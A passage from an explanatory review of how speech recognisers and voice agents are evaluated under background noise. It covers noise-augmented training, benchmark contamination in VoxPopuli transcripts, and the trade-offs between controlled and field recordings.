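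Noise also lowered the score for speaking at the right moment, by 0.12 for cascades and 0.076 for speech-to-speech models on a scale from 0 to 1. Café chatter can make an agent act as if the caller is still talking or has started again. A test that plays one recording and waits for one answer cannot detect these timing errors.

EVA-Bench also measures how reliably a system succeeds. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its chance of completing it k times in a row is pᵏ. Noise that lowers p from 90% to 80% lowers the chance of five successes in a row from 59% to 33%, so a ten-point drop can matter more to someone who uses an agent every day than to someone who calls once. One cascade built on GPT-5.4 met the benchmark's accuracy standard in 50% of its clean trials. That standard requires following company policy and speaking key details correctly, as well as completing the task.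 The cascade passed at least one of five trials in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five was 22%.

### Does training on noise help?

The ImageNet-C paper discourages training on the benchmark's 15 types of corruption because this would inflate the scores. A model trained on them may learn what each one looks like but perform no better on photos taken through a greasy lens, which is not one of the 15.

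Training speech models on noise works best when the noise resembles the noise in use. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, gave Whisper 50 hours of further training to translate English speech into Hindi. After training on clean speech, its translations had a word error rate of 57.2%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training speech raised this to 62.7%, while adding noise recorded in 12 kinds of places lowered it to 55.6%. Simulated noise with the same frequencies, changes in loudness, sudden sounds and background voices gave 55.5%. SeamlessM4T, another translation model, showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

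These gains are small, and the comparison does not separate clean test speech from noisy test speech. The simulator also copies the statistics of recordings from known places, so the result doesn't show that it would prepare a model for unrecorded places. But Gaussian noise, which is commonly used for testing, was clearly a poor choice for training.

*SimClass* (2025) is a stronger check because it tested recognisers on real classroom recordings. Those trained with simulated classroom noise did significantly better than those trained with adult babble. On one of the two sets of recordings, training on simulated data also beat training on a limited amount of real classroom speech.

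Noise training can also backfire. Jain and colleagues mixed babble into a quarter of their training clips and tested systems that use both sound and lip movements. These are some of the word error rates, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Without noise training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two collections of scripted speech | Recorded talks, −10 dB | 78.6 | 30.8 |
| Recorded talks | Video calls, 10 dB | 39.0 | 69.5 |
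| Video calls | Video calls, 10 dB | 18.5 | 16.2 |

In the first row, the training made the system far better at handling noise in the kind of speech it was trained on. In the second, it made the system much worse on natural conversation, even though the noise in both tests was babble. Jain and colleagues conclude that the system had overfitted to rehearsed talks with artificial babble, and that training on more varied speech removes the problem.

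Their results for sound alone fit this conclusion less well. For the system with the most varied training speech, the published word error rate on video calls at 10 dB is 17.3% without noise training and 31.0% with it. The 17.3% may be a mislabelled result for sound and lips together, because it is barely above the 16.4% that the sound-only system scored on clean calls.

### Have speech recognisers learned the benchmark itself?

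A recogniser can also learn recurring patterns in a benchmark's transcripts. In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues looked for this in 11 open models, mainly using VoxPopuli, a public collection of speeches from the European Parliament. Its transcripts contain many mistakes, such as often leaving out the "thank you" when a speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President". A recogniser that transcribes the speech accurately should include those words and lose marks for them.

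The researchers looked for mistakes in the transcripts by comparing them with the output of four speech recognisers. They marked the places where all four recognisers agreed with each other but not with the transcript, which came to about 3% of the words. In a sample that people had also checked, the checkers had corrected 93% of the marked places.

The six best-scoring models, with word error rates of 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the transcripts' mistakes. Models with word error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. When 3% of the words in the transcripts are wrong, reproducing 30% of those mistakes would lower the measured word error rate by roughly 0.9 points, while reproducing 10% would lower it by roughly 0.3. The difference of 0.6 points is nearly as large as the gap between the two groups of models.

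The recognisers seem to respond to how the benchmark recordings sound. Copies of the test speakers' voices triggered the same mistakes, but for many models a generic voice reading the same words triggered fewer. In five models, adding a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a parliamentary recording largely stopped this behaviour, while adding more parliamentary speech did not. On new voices, the models mostly wrote what the speaker said, so their benchmark scores overstate their ability, but the behaviour does little harm in real use.

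This complicates noise tests built on public recordings. Added noise removed the habit in some models but not in others. If noise stops a model from recognising the benchmark, its word error rate rises because it loses an unfair advantage, even if it recognises speech just as well. The effect is probably less than a point, but the leading recognisers in the audiobook test lost even less than that at 10 dB.

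The study does not show that developers trained on the test recordings. Although 40% of the test speakers also appear in the public training set, the models reproduced mistakes for these speakers no more often than for the others. Choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores could have the same effect as training on the test recordings. Lebryk and colleagues recommend private test sets. Their employer, Hume AI, has its own benchmark, which Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) describe in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*. They group speech by accent, emotion, background sound and type of conversation, and conclude that such speech exposes failures that clean tests miss.

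### Controlled noise or field recordings?

Artificial noise is useful for finding the cause of a failure because testers can change the noise and nothing else. *SimClass* notes that this is impossible with a recording of a real classroom. Saini and colleagues add that recordings of dinner parties and meetings combine overlapping voices, hesitations and distant microphones, so they are good for testing a whole system but poor for isolating one problem.

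Comparing results with and without noise also keeps testers from blaming noise for errors it didn't cause. Ivry and colleagues describe an experiment in which Laskar and colleagues turned written requests for software tools into speech and added noise. The models' accuracy changed only modestly between noise levels, so a low score in noise would mostly have reflected mistakes that the models made anyway.

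Field recordings are useful because they include problems nobody thought to simulate. The recogniser that got 3% of words wrong on recorded talks got 27% wrong on video calls, with no added noise. Only a representative sample of real calls can show how often an agent fails in use. Such a sample is expensive, raises privacy problems and needs careful transcripts. Once it is public, models can also adapt to it.

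Each kind of test therefore supports a different claim. A controlled test can show, for example, that babble at 10 dB adds five points to a model's word error rate on recorded talks. That increase cannot predict how many words the model will get wrong on real calls. A field test might show that it gets a quarter of them wrong, but not whether noise, accents or fast speech caused the errors. Simulated phone calls such as those in τ-Voice and EVA-Bench show whether a wrong word leads to a failed task, but their callers are synthetic. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated callers are more patient than real people and never forget anything.

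Few tests use real speech and also check the outcome. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, reviewed research up to October 2, 2026, and found 91 studies that evaluate spoken interaction. Only 13 checked what the agent had actually done, for example by looking at a database. Of the 21 benchmarks that test tasks or tool use, five used real human speech, and Negi and colleagues name only one of these that carried out the agent's commands, using stand-in services. An AI assistant helped select and classify the studies, so the counts may be slightly off.

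A model can take plausible actions far more often than correct ones. Negi and colleagues cite a report on NemotronLabs VoiceChat, a model that can use tools while it talks. The model scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools, but only 33.0% when every detail of the command also had to be right. The report includes no check of what the commands did.

Negi and colleagues suggest replaying recorded requests from real people to an agent and checking the results in a database. A tester could also replay copies of the recordings with café noise added, to measure how much of the failure rate comes from noise. To find out whether a cheaper artificial test predicts real failures, the tester could run both on ten or more agents and see whether the same agents' scores drop most in each.
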